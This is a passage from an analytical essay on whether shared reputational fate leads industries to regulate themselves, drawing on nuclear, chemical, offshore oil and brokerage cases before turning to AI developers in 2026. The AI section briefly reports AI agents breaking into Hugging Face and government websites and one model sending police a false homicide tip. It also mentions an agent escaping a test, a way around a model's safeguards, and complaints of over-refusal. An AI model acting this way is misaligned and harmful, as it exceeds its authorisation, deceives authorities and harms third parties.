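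The most serious omission is firms that can't pay D. A firm is judgment-proof if it lacks the assets to pay for the harm it may cause. Its owners can lose no more than the firm is worth, so the prospect of paying damages deters them too little. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, treats this as the textbook reason liability alone fails to produce enough care. Trout works for an AI insurance company and has an interest in the remedy he studies, but the point about assets is standard in the economics of accidents.

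Judgment-proofness weakens both conditions in the model. Suppose that each of the five firms is worth $4 billion and s is still 0.5. Bankruptcy now limits a firm's loss to $4 billion, down from $10 billion for its own accident and $5 billion for a rival's. Acting alone, a firm therefore gains only $80 million a year from care. Its benefit from enforcement on all five firms falls from $600 million to $400 million, which no longer covers the cost. Firms with little to lose thus have less reason to be careful or to want careful rivals. They are also hard to discipline, because a fine larger than a firm's assets deters it no more than a fine equal to them.

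Trout lists other distortions that work in a similar way. If managers expect a government rescue, which he calls "charity hazard", their own estimate of D falls. Overconfident managers may think p is already low and see little point in paying to reduce it.

### Why outsiders blame the whole group

The model takes s as given, so it can't explain why a careful firm should suffer for a careless one. Jean Tirole's *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (1993) gives a formal account of how this happens. It defines a group's reputation by the average past behaviour of its members, and its central assumption is that outsiders see each member's record imperfectly. Outsiders use the group's reputation only because they can't see every record perfectly, and members have a reason to protect it only if outsiders can see something of their individual records.

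In Tirole's main model, a buyer meets a new supplier in each period. The buyer can trust the supplier with a valuable job or offer a lesser one where cheating does less damage. Some suppliers never cheat, some always do, and the rest, whom he calls opportunists, cheat when it pays. Buyers sometimes discover that a supplier has cheated before. In a simplified version where the chance of discovery doesn't depend on how often the supplier has cheated, opportunists stay honest if

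G < x·δ·(B − b)

Here G is the gain from cheating in one period, x is the probability that a buyer knows about past cheating, and δ, a number below 1, is the weight a supplier puts on the next period's income. B − b is the extra income from being trusted with the valuable job. If that extra income is $100 million, x is 0.3 and δ is 0.9, opportunists won't cheat for a gain below $27 million.

This works only if buyers trust suppliers whose records look clean. They do when most of the group is honest, so a clean record is worth keeping. When most of the group is dishonest, buyers suspect everyone, so opportunists gain nothing from a clean record and may as well cheat, which justifies the suspicion. Tirole proves that either situation can sustain itself in the same group with the same members, provided that buyers are neither very well nor very badly informed.

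Tirole then asks what happens if a one-time temptation leads everyone to cheat once. Those who cheated have already damaged their records, so they keep cheating. Newcomers have done nothing wrong, but buyers can't tell them from the old cheats. If suspicion takes long enough to fade, newcomers also do better by cheating, so they start cheating. The group never recovers, even after every original cheat has left. A crackdown lasting one period doesn't help, because suspicion outlasts it. Tirole offers this as an example, not a general law, and in it the whole group misbehaves at once, so it is only suggestive about an industry in which one firm has had an accident.

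Tirole also considers groups whose customers can't see individual members' records, such as a car factory's workers, since few buyers know who built their car. The workers still have a reason to do good work if the firm can dismiss those it catches doing bad work and the job pays well enough to be worth keeping. A firm with a bad reputation earns less and pays its workers less, so the threat of dismissal is weaker. Tirole says the analysis applies to any organisation that chooses its members and can freely expel them. On this account, expulsion from an industry body deters only if membership brings something valuable, as INPO membership does because NEIL requires it for insurance. But Tirole assumes that the group expels everyone it catches, which leaves open whether rivals would vote to expel one another.

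In 2002 the management scholars Andrew King, Michael Lenox and Michael Barnett applied similar reasoning to whole industries. They argued that competitors share a "reputation commons", like a fishery or a pasture open to all. The ecologist Garrett Hardin had argued in 1968 that people overuse such resources because each user keeps the whole gain and shares the damage. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom later documented communities that avoided overuse by negotiating rules, monitoring one another and enforcing the rules. One firm can damage an industry's reputation for every firm in it, although a reputation can't be used up like a stock of fish. Barnett and King argued in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008) that the commons exists only where one firm's conduct affects how people judge another.

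Officials can also harm a firm's rivals when they find it easier to treat an industry as a unit. Barnett and King give the example of Superfund, the American programme for cleaning up toxic waste. The government couldn't tell which companies had contributed to the dumps, so it charged all chemical producers a fee. In such cases s can be positive even if customers have no trouble telling careful firms from careless ones.

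Lenox gives another reason why a careful firm can't easily separate itself from its rivals by publishing its own safety record. Outsiders can't interpret the figures without comparable ones from its competitors, and activists may single out the firm that publishes because it has given them something to criticise.

In practice, s varies a lot. Barnett and King summarise stock-market studies from the 1980s. One found that a recall by a drug company lowered the value of 50 rival firms by 1 percent. It also found that when Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more than the company issuing the recall, so s may sometimes exceed 1. These studies measure investors' expectations, and Barnett and King point out that they don't separate the possible causes.

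Barnett and King also expect a major crisis to raise s, because it changes what people notice. After the attacks of September 2001, for example, small lapses in airline security that had gone unnoticed became news. This would help explain why nuclear owners who had ignored one another for years organised within months of Three Mile Island. It also means firms may find binding rules worthwhile only after the kind of accident the rules are meant to prevent.

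The model adds up the damage from each firm's accidents, so every additional careful firm helps by the same amount. *Weak Links and the Management of Reputational Interdependencies*, a study of European chlorine companies, raises the possibility that industry reputation increasingly behaves as a "weak link" good, where the worst contributor largely determines what everyone gets. A partial agreement like the one among 17 firms would then be worth little, because any of the 83 outsiders could undo its benefits.

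### Will the enforcer be strict enough?

So far we have assumed that the enforcer makes everyone comply. But an industry body answers to its members, who may prefer weak enforcement. DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty (2005), in *Self-Regulation and Government Oversight*, modelled this problem using fraud in financial services. A customer hires an agent to make an investment, and only the agent sees how well it does. The agent can falsely report a poor result and pocket the difference. A self-regulatory organization decides what share of reported poor results to investigate and how heavily to punish fraud, and it aims to make its members, the agents, as well off as possible.

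*Self-Regulatory Organizations under the Shadow of Governmental Oversight* (Van Koten and Ortmann, 2014) explains that a customer has two ways to keep an agent honest. One is the threat of punishment, which works only if somebody investigates. The other is a bonus for reporting a good result. If the agents' self-regulatory body investigates less, customers have to offer bigger bonuses, which go to the body's members. DeMarzo and colleagues prove that the body therefore investigates less than customers would choose. Although the agents compete with one another for business, control of enforcement gives them market power as a group. The agents' lack of wealth (judgment-proofness) also plays a part, because it limits what any fine can take from them.

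This model leaves out shared fate, because one agent's fraud doesn't hurt the others. Members of the body profit from laxity here, while in the accident model they suffer from it. Most industries probably have some of both. Even in the accident model, firms count only their own losses. With five firms and a spillover of 0.1, none of them wants the rules, but the rules would be worth their cost to society if each accident also did more than $11 billion of uncompensated harm to the public.

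On the same problem, *Reputations, Investigations and Self Regulation* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2007) later found that an industry body's investigations can leave customers worse off than they would be without such a body. Customers can punish an agent by taking their business elsewhere, and the body's investigations can displace that penalty. By clearing its members, an industry body might weaken customer discipline that already worked.

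The 2005 model gives a more encouraging result when a government can also investigate. Government investigations cost more, and customers pay for them, so some customers leave. The industry body therefore investigates just enough that the government has no reason to step in. Van Koten and Ortmann turned this into a laboratory game with small payoffs. In their baseline version, the body could investigate none, 32 percent or 67 percent of poor results. Without a government, it would choose 32 percent, which gives members 17 points and customers 7. With a government, choosing 32 percent would provoke extra investigations and cut the members' payoff to 10. The body does better to choose 67 percent, which gives members 11 and customers 13, and the government does not step in. Van Koten and Ortmann report that players behaved as the theory predicts. This is evidence about the logic of the threat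 more than about real regulators.

DeMarzo and colleagues assume that the government sees how strict the body is before deciding what to do. van Koten (2018), in *Self-regulation and Meta-regulation*, examines what happens if the government can find this out only afterwards. The body can then announce strict rules and apply lax ones, and the government, expecting this, has no reason to hold back. In his model, the body does no investigations and leaves them all to the government. In the earlier game, if both sides choose without seeing the other's choice, the body chooses no investigations and the government chooses 67 percent. The members get 8 and the customers 6, so both are worse off than when the government could see what the body was doing.

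Under Van Koten's fairly light remedy, a government agency would check that the industry body does what it has announced and penalise it if it doesn't. The agency would not inspect the members itself. The check is harder when the body keeps its findings secret, as INPO does with its grades.

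## Do the conditions explain success and failure in other industries?

Three other American industries had some of the nuclear owners' advantages and lacked others. A disaster affected the whole chemical industry, but no regulator backed its safety programme. A disaster also affected the whole offshore drilling industry, but its technology kept changing. Securities brokers number in the thousands and have little to fear from one another's failures, but the law makes nearly all of them join an industry body.

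### Chemicals after Bhopal

On 3 December 1984 a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked a toxic gas that killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. American chemical companies soon faced the problem described in premise 1 of the shared-fate argument. King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) cites polls showing that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished between companies. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 percent. Insurers also treated the companies as a group. Barnett and King cite a broker who said in 1985 that underwriters were ready to turn down any business connected with chemicals, even if it posed no danger to the public.

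The industry's main trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a set of safety and environmental codes that every member had to adopt. Its roughly 180 members made most of the industry's output. Jennifer Nash, who studied such environmental codes, argues that trade associations impose them only in industries that the public considers untrustworthy, unsafe or lacking in self-control. That supports part of the shared-fate argument, since a common threat does seem to lead companies to found an industry body.

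The codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no targets. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction" of waste without saying how much. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and its chief executive signed the assessment, but nobody outside the company had to check it. The association could revoke a company's membership, but King and Lenox report that it had never done so for noncompliance with the codes. One of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Cunningham (1994), in *Policing Pollution*, had already identified collective action problems in the programme.

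It is unusually easy to test whether members became cleaner, because American factories, members or not, have had to report their toxic emissions to the government since 1987. King and Lenox used the reports for 1987 to 1996 from 3,606 chemical plants owned by about 1,500 firms. The programme included 130 of those firms in 1990 and 160 by 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then predicted each plant's emissions from its size and line of business, and scored each firm on how far its plants were above or below the prediction.

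None of King and Lenox's comparisons showed that members cleaned up faster than non-members. In the simplest one, a member's score improved by 0.045 less each year than a similar non-member's. That gap is small relative to the standard deviation of yearly improvement, which was about 0.4, but it is unlikely to be chance. It might reflect some unmeasured difference between firms that join and firms that don't, so King and Lenox also compared each firm only with itself over time. In that comparison, they could not distinguish the gap from zero, but the test is weak because few firms joined or left in those years.

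Their before-and-after comparison gave a similar result. From 1990, the yearly percentage cut in emissions grew by about 11 percentage points among non-members but only about 2 among members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have shifted critics' attention to non-members. They also found that firms with higher emissions than their size and sector predicted were more likely to be members, which fits Lenox's worry that poor performers join for protection.

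These results don't show that members did nothing, since the whole industry nearly halved its toxic emissions over the period. Members may also have looked dirtier than they were because they reported more carefully. The programme was a response to accidents, but King and Lenox measured routine emissions because accidents are too rare to be much use in judging any one firm.

Barnett and King tested a different effect, the damage one company's accident did to other companies. They searched newspapers for accidents at chemical plants and refineries between 1980 and 2000 and found 359 candidates. They kept 92 in which somebody was hurt or killed and no other company news could explain a change in the share price. They excluded Bhopal as too extreme. For each accident, they took the other firms in a sample of 735 with chemical operations and compared their share price changes over five days with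 the changes expected from the wider stock market's movement.

A firm that had an average accident, with three or four people injured, lost about 1.4 percent of its value. Other firms in the same line of business lost about 0.3 percent before Bhopal, about 1.1 percent between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, and almost nothing after that. If the 1.4 percent loss stayed the same throughout, the spillover s in the previous section's model rose from roughly 0.2 to 0.8 and then fell to around zero.

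The estimates are noisy, because the accidents and the other factors studied explain only 1 or 2 percent of the movement in share prices. Something else that changed around 1990 could also account for part of the improvement. Barnett and King checked whether Bhopal was simply fading from memory, but time since the disaster was not a significant factor. The best evidence for the programme's influence is that the improvement came mainly from accidents at member firms, which did less harm to other firms than before. Non-members benefited as much as members did.

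The likely reason is public relations. Member companies gave thousands of plant tours, worked with local officials and advertised heavily. One city manager who toured an Exxon plant said he had lost his fears, though he didn't expect industry to be safe all the time. Barnett and King did not measure this outreach directly, so the explanation is plausible but unproven.

The two studies suggest that the industry reduced the spillover without making its members measurably cleaner. The shared-fate argument leaves out this possibility. A company that fears a rival's accident can press the rival to be more careful, or it can help persuade the public not to blame everyone. Persuasion is cheaper and doesn't offend other members of the association. King and Lenox contrast chemical companies with fishermen, who suffer directly when somebody overfishes. Pollution hurts other chemical companies only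 through public opinion, so their association can work on that instead. If it succeeds, its members have less reason to police one another.

In *The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation*, Lenox used ten years of chemical industry data to study why firms stayed in the programme. He found evidence that they took part to maintain a benefit to the whole industry, rather than to gain advantages open only to members. Free-riding did not destroy the programme, but a company could support it without changing much at its plants. Barnett and King report that the programme's leadership changed after several articles suggested it had not reduced members' pollution, and that the new leaders reportedly disciplined some lax members. Outsiders' data may have led to discipline that the members' own meetings had not produced.

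### Offshore oil after Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010 a blowout at a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 men on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig and caused the largest oil spill in American waters. The disaster also hurt other companies. The government imposed a moratorium on drilling, and *Changing Business as Usual* cites early reports that insurance premiums rose by up to 50 percent for deepwater rigs, no matter who ran them.

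The oil spill commission thought this gave oil companies the same motive that nuclear owners had after Three Mile Island. The companies could also afford an inspectorate, and they knew more about drilling than any government agency was likely to. The government had more power over them than over utilities, because it owns the oil under federal waters and could require companies to join a safety body in order to drill there.

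But the commission also saw differences between offshore drilling and nuclear power. Rigs move and drill into new geology each time. Rex Tillerson, then head of ExxonMobil, told the commission that the industry was always taking new technologies to new environments. Oil companies range from global giants to small independents, and none does all the work on its own wells. On the Deepwater Horizon, Transocean ran the rig for BP and Halliburton supplied the cement, so anyone inspecting BP would also have had to judge its contractors. Companies guard their technology from one another, and Michael Bromwich, then the government's offshore regulator, expected them to resist inspections that might reveal it. Executives would need assurance that joint safety work would not expose them to antitrust claims.

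The commission still recommended an industry safety body and suggested that it start with the most dangerous wells, protect trade secrets, and have each company report its audit scores to its directors and insurers.

The commission was firmer that the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association, should not run the body. The institute wrote technical standards that the Interior Department adopted as federal regulations, but it also lobbied against regulation. One industry representative told the commission that the standards had come to express the "lowest common denominator", which almost every operator could already meet. For years the institute also opposed a rule requiring each company to have a complete system for managing safety, and the Interior Department announced that rule only after the blowout. The industry's weak self-regulation had also weakened the government's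 rules.

The companies cooperated fastest on equipment for containing the next spill. In July 2010 four of the five largest created the Marine Well Containment Company, with $1 billion to build a system that could capture oil from a blown-out well. Membership is open to every operator in the Gulf, and non-members can buy access to the system. This cooperation doesn't require any company to inspect another or to drill more carefully.

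In 2011 the industry founded a safety body, the Center for Offshore Safety, but placed it within the American Petroleum Institute, against the commission's advice. The Center publishes good practices, collects safety data and certifies companies whose safety management systems pass an outside audit. It can withhold a certificate, but only the federal government can stop a company from drilling. The Center also has no equivalent of the nuclear owners' insurer, which makes leaving INPO very costly.

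The commission's most useful evidence about regulation is that, from 2004 to 2009, the death rate per hour worked offshore was more than four times as high in American waters as in European ones, although many of the same companies operated in both. The comparison is crude because conditions and reporting may differ, but it suggests that the companies' fear for their shared reputation can't explain the difference, since they had the same reputation to protect in both places. The commission attributed the gap to different cultures and regulatory systems. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988, for example, Britain made operators responsible for identifying and controlling their hazards.

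Shared fate may also weaken between disasters. After the Exxon Valdez tanker spill of 1989, the oil industry promised substantial funding for spill response research. According to the commission, companies soon forgot the promise.

### Securities brokers

Most brokers have little reason to fear a competitor's misconduct, because if a broker cheats a client, the others lose little and may gain the client. The industry is also by far the most crowded of the four, and FINRA counts more than 3,200 member firms and 630,000 registered people. Smith (2026), FINRA's head of complex investigations, told Congress that FINRA's members include most broker-dealers doing business in the United States.

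In a financial crisis, the collapse of one large bank can bring down others. Law professor Saule Omarova has written about Wall Street as a "community of fate" in this sense. But the damage spreads through debts and falling asset prices, mostly from the largest institutions, so a small brokerage has little reason to report another firm's dishonest sales pitch.

Even the largest investment banks, which had much more to fear from one another, failed to control their risks. In 2004 the SEC let them assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. The oil spill commission recounts that the SEC's chairman ended the programme four years later, calling it "fundamentally flawed", after firms such as Bear Stearns misjudged how a fall in house prices would affect them. But because each bank was checking itself, this is stronger evidence against lenient supervision than against peer inspection.

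FINRA therefore relies on the state for the pressure that shared fate might otherwise provide. An essay from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes how this arrangement developed. In 1934 Congress left stock exchanges largely free to govern themselves. William O. Douglas, who chaired the SEC later that decade, wanted the government to keep a shotgun "behind the door" and hoped never to use it. Congress then extended the approach to brokers who traded outside the exchanges, and their association later became FINRA. By 1975 the self-regulators had fallen short often enough that Congress gave the SEC power to review more of their rules and penalties, to change the rules and to enforce the law directly. The essay criticizes how far the SEC's control has grown but accepts that some of the growth was justified.

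FINRA's strongest sanction, expulsion, also depends on the state. Expulsion can put a firm out of business, so courts limit how FINRA uses it. In a preliminary ruling in a case brought by Alpine Securities, a federal appeals court concluded that FINRA probably could not use a fast-track procedure to expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the case.

Supporters of supervised SROs, including one who proposed AI regulation in Lawfare, present them as an established answer to collective action problems. FINRA shows that an industry body can last for decades without much shared fate, as long as membership is compulsory. It is less clear whether FINRA is strict enough. Critics complain that its fines are low, and FinTech Global's *FINRA loosens grip as deregulation push accelerates* reports that some firms are moving from an examination every four years to one every six, compared with every two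 at INPO. FINRA's chief executive, Robert Cook, says it should focus on the right outcome instead of "case numbers, fine amounts". That is reasonable, but it makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether enforcement is working.

### Which conditions track the outcomes

The table lists the three premises and the two other conditions that seemed to matter in the nuclear case. The ratings are rough judgements.

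| | Nuclear power | Chemicals | Offshore oil | Brokers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared fate | Strong after 1979 | Strong after 1984, weak after 1989 | Strong after 2010 | Weak |
| Number of firms | 26 owners in 2010 | About 1,500, of which 130 to 160 in the programme | A few giants, many smaller operators | More than 3,200 |
| Stability | High | Moderate, with varied plants | Low | Moderate |
| Rivalry | Weak | Strong | Strong | Strong |
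| State backing for the industry body | Strong | None | Weak | Strong |
| Outcome | Much better performance, though INPO's share is uncertain | Smaller spillover, no faster cuts in emissions | No equivalent of INPO | A lasting body with mixed enforcement |

The chemical industry comes closest to meeting all three premises. It had many firms with a disaster in common, and its management codes could stay in force while individual plants changed. By the shared-fate argument, the firms should have funded an enforcer and obeyed it. They set up a programme, but it had almost no enforcement for its first decade. Nuclear owners had a much better record with only 26 firms. The number of firms therefore doesn't match the outcomes, and the only really large membership is required by law.

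Shared fate seems to explain why industries start self-regulatory bodies better than it explains how strict those bodies become. Three of the four industries acted after a disaster that hurt all their firms. The brokers needed no such disaster because Congress supplied the structure. The chemical industry is a counterexample to the idea that shared fate is sufficient for enforcement, and brokers are a counterexample to the idea that it is necessary. The first is weaker if Responsible Care should be judged on accidents, and the second is weaker if FINRA enforces too little to count as a case of enforcement.

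State backing tracks the outcomes best. The two industries with a strong agency behind the industry body have real inspections and penalties, which the other two lacked. Electric utilities offer a closer comparison. According to the oil spill commission, they resisted regulation of coal ash, the waste from coal-fired power stations, and relied on a voluntary plan while the federal environmental agency held back. In 2008 an earthen dam in Tennessee failed and released more than a billion gallons of ash. Its owner, the Tennessee Valley Authority, also ran nuclear plants under INPO's inspection, so it faced strict peer review for its reactors and almost none for its ash. The hazards differ, though, and an ash spill doesn't frighten the public away from electricity as a meltdown might.

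The Interior Department's reliance on the petroleum institute's standards shows that state backing can also be weaker than it looks. The commission praised civil aviation for letting engineers employed by manufacturers approve technical data on the government's behalf. But after two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, congressional investigators blamed excessive delegation to Boeing, among other causes. An agency's ability to reach its own judgement and act on it seems to be what matters.

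Four cases can't show much beyond this. Five conditions, each present or absent, allow 32 combinations, and the table covers only four of them. The outcomes are also hard to compare, because they include reactor performance, emissions, the form of a new organisation and the frequency of inspections. Even the nuclear success was incomplete. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through most of the steel in one part of the reactor vessel's lid, which INPO and the federal regulator had both missed for years.

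The direction of cause is also uncertain. Governments may find it easier to support an industry body when its firms are already easy to inspect, as with reactors at fixed sites. The effects of rivalry are hard to separate from those of state backing. Rivalry was weak only among nuclear owners, who had the best results. Brokers compete hard under a strong supervisor, and their results are middling. That would be expected if both rivalry and state backing mattered, but one industry isn't enough to show that they do.

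## Does an accident at one AI developer harm the others?

Shared fate helped persuade nuclear plant owners, chemical companies and oil companies to set up industry bodies. In October 2026 Anthropic told investors that AI developers are in the same position, warning in the prospectus for its planned share sale that a serious incident "involving any frontier AI" could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation. These could hurt Anthropic even if its own models had caused no harm, according to KSAT's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (2026).

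Anthropic's prospectus states premise 1 of the shared-fate argument, but a prospectus is weak evidence. A company selling shares has a legal reason to list anything that might go wrong, and Anthropic listed 93 pages of risks. The events of 2026 are a better test because most of them began at a single company.

### The argument for an "AI Three Mile Island"

Trout argues that customers usually know the reputation of an industry or a company better than the quality of a particular product, so a careless firm can benefit from the reputation its competitors have earned. He thinks this matters little for a chatbot's everyday reliability, since anyone can look up how often it makes things up. But a company that builds an AI system into its operations can hardly judge what might go wrong, because the system is complex, changes fast, and was trained on data the company can't inspect.

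Trout thinks the market is already responding to small and medium failures, because insurers and some developers now offer to cover the losses. He worries more about rare disasters. There had been no such AI disaster when he wrote in 2025, so he reasoned from other industries. Demand for flights fell after fatal crashes and after the attacks of September 2001. After the Fukushima accident of 2011, Japan shut down nearly all its reactors for several years. Accidents abroad also strengthened anti-nuclear movements in Germany and Switzerland. An AI disaster would probably get as much attention, and the public is already pessimistic about the technology. In the extreme case, Trout expects a new "AI winter", in which the whole industry shrinks or collapses.

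He sees two reasons why developers would fail to prevent this on their own. One is free-riding. The other is the "unilateralist's curse", described by the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, which applies even to well-meaning developers. If each developer decides alone whether a system is safe to release, the most optimistic one decides for everybody. Suppose that each of five developers has a 5 percent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe, and that their mistakes are independent. The chance that at least one of them releases it is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 percent. With 20 developers it is 64 percent. So well-meaning firms would also want somebody to check their judgement.

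One episode in Trout's nuclear history weakens the hopeful side of his argument. The owner of Three Mile Island sued the company that built the reactor, and the case began to expose damaging information about both companies. Other plant owners pressed for a settlement, and the case ended abruptly out of court. Shared fate gave the owners a reason to improve their plants, but also a reason to hide from the public how bad some plants were.

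The analogy also assumes that outsiders would treat AI developers as a group, as they treated nuclear plants. Trout gives reasons to expect this but had no AI accident to test it on.

### The June restrictions

The shutdown of Fable 5 is the best-documented case in which one developer's trouble may have spread to another. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using it and Mythos 5. Anthropic turned both models off for everyone. According to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the ban was the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July, after adding safeguards.

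Anthropic defended itself partly by saying, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same software flaws. It added that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially stop all new releases by frontier developers. Anthropic had an obvious interest in presenting its problem as one that everyone shared. If officials believed the company, they had a reason to look at OpenAI as well.

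By 25 June the White House had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, the model family that includes Sol, to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval* reports that officials approved access customer by customer. A White House official later denied that OpenAI had needed permission, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). OpenAI released the models widely on 9 July.

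The order of events suggests a spillover, and The Information described a "new normal" for companies about to release advanced models. But an unnamed source told Axios that OpenAI had begun discussing the release with the administration before Anthropic's shutdown. By this account, officials stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. If so, they would have stepped in even if nobody had found a flaw in Fable 5, and the two companies just had similar products at the same time.

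The shutdown may not have been a response to an accident. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* summarises a Washington Post report that the conflict began before Fable 5 came out. On 2 June Anthropic had given 150 more organisations access to an earlier Mythos model, which reportedly led to conflict with the White House. Anthropic was also already in a dispute with the Pentagon. On this reading, the events of June were mostly a dispute between the government and one company.

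The precedent set by the export-control order is probably the more lasting spillover. The R Street Institute, a think tank, warned that the order had become "a standing policy tool" that officials could use against any lab, according to TechCentral. Other developers now have to plan for that possibility, even if the government's talks with OpenAI had nothing to do with Anthropic.

The spillover is hard to estimate. In the earlier model, five firms needed a spillover (s) above 0.375 to want binding rules. Anthropic lost 19 days of sales of models that customers were already using, while OpenAI lost about two weeks of wide sales of a new model. If Anthropic's trouble caused all of OpenAI's delay, s might well have been above 0.375, but it was close to zero if officials would have delayed GPT-5.6 anyway.

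The restrictions also didn't affect all competitors equally. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) describes Meta and Musk's AI company as trying aggressively to catch up, and both released updated models in the same week as OpenAI. If officials restrict models based on capability, the spillover falls on the leader's closest rival, while companies further behind gain time. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reports that David Sacks publicly objected to the restrictions, which shows that a government focused on the race with China may not keep such measures for long.

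### Whom officials investigate

In July OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Congressional inquiries followed, and OpenAI paused some of its work. OpenAI's agents also hacked government websites, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. Engadget adds that in October Anthropic's models tried to get into government sites, and one sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide.

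The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, investigated these incidents. News of its investigation into AI labs came out on 30 September, one day after the White House Accord (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). Curi (2026) first reported, in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, that the agency sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic in mid-October. According to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*, each demand ran to more than 50 pages and covered incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. The agency also planned to make senior executives testify.

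The first two companies to receive subpoenas in the FTC's reportedly industry-wide investigation had both had incidents of their own, so their subpoenas aren't clear evidence of shared fate. There would be a spillover if the FTC investigated a company because of an incident at another. That may happen, since Engadget reports that the FTC planned to send demands to other AI companies later.

An earlier example fits better. In September 2025 the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how their chatbots affect children. According to Axios' *OpenAI, Meta, Google, xAI face chatbot scrutiny from FTC* (2025), the lawsuits over chatbot companions at that time were against OpenAI, Google and Character.AI, so the orders also reached companies that those suits did not target. But the orders were part of a general study with no specific law enforcement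 purpose, so they burdened the recipients much less than a shutdown would.

State officials have concentrated on OpenAI. A coalition of state attorneys general was investigating the company in June 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026). Eight states sued it in October over ChatGPT's effects on young people. The Pentagon's dispute was with Anthropic alone. In February, after Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for all lawful purposes, Trump told federal agencies to stop using them and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk.

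| Government action | Reason | Companies affected | Spread to others? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC orders, September 2025 | Chatbots' effects on children | Seven, including OpenAI, Meta and Alphabet | Yes, but only as a study |
| Pentagon designation, February 2026 | Anthropic's limits on military use | Anthropic | No |
| Export controls, June 2026 | A way around Fable 5's safeguards | Anthropic | Possibly to OpenAI |
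| FTC subpoenas, October 2026 | Incidents at both companies | OpenAI and Anthropic | Not at first |
| Eight states' lawsuit, October 2026 | ChatGPT's effects on young people | OpenAI | No |

Officials seem to act against several companies when they worry about a type of product, and against one company when they object to its conduct. A company can't be sure in advance how officials will see an accident. If an agent breaks out of a test, they could blame the developer's carelessness or worry that all such agents might do the same.

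### Does the public tell the companies apart?

CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) cites an AP-NORC poll in which 64 percent said that AI was developing "too fast". The result fits shared fate, because people who think AI is moving too fast may support limits on every developer. But the question wasn't about who is to blame for any particular incident, and someone who worries about jobs and has never heard of Hugging Face could give the same answer. Public pessimism also predates the incidents, since Trout had already cited an April 2025 Pew survey as evidence of it.

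A better test would measure how much people trust each company before and after an accident at one of them. If trust in Google fell after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, that would be a spillover through public opinion. If it rose instead, s would be negative for Google.

There are reasons to expect either result. Most people never bought anything directly from a chemical company, which may be why only those living near a plant could tell one company from another. But many people use ChatGPT or Claude and know them by name. Axios reports that some early testers of GPT-5.6 thought Fable 5 had more raw intelligence but GPT-5.6 was more reliable for regular tasks. However, people who can compare two chatbots' answers still know very little about the companies' security or private tests, where most of the 2026 incidents began. So even users who see the products as different might well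 assume they carry the same dangers.

Public opinion can harm AI developers even if it doesn't change what people buy. A voter who keeps using Claude can still support a law that restricts every developer.

### Customers and business partners

An accident at one company benefits its competitors if customers switch to them. Some of Anthropic's customers had a reason to switch in June. In National Law Review, lawyers advised companies to find any internal tool that used Fable 5 or Mythos 5 and to consider disabling or rerouting it. Some of that work could go to Anthropic's older model Opus 4.8, which stayed available, and some to other developers. But OpenAI couldn't take full advantage, because officials were also limiting access to its newest model. Any business Anthropic lost therefore had to go to OpenAI's older models or to companies further behind.

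Fable 5's return gave customers another reason to consider competitors. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, the new safeguards blocked some cybersecurity questions and passed them to Opus 4.8, and users complained that the model now refused basic biology questions and restricted coding tasks more heavily. Hugging Face turned to a Chinese model while fighting off the July attack because safeguards on American models got in the way of its defence, according to a Fortune story that Kahn lists in his newsletter. One emergency doesn't show a lasting shift, but it does show that a competitor can gain from the precautions that follow an accident, even if nobody blames the company that had it.

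Kahn also reported in July that Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, almost equalled the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Better alternatives make it easier for customers to avoid restrictions on American developers.

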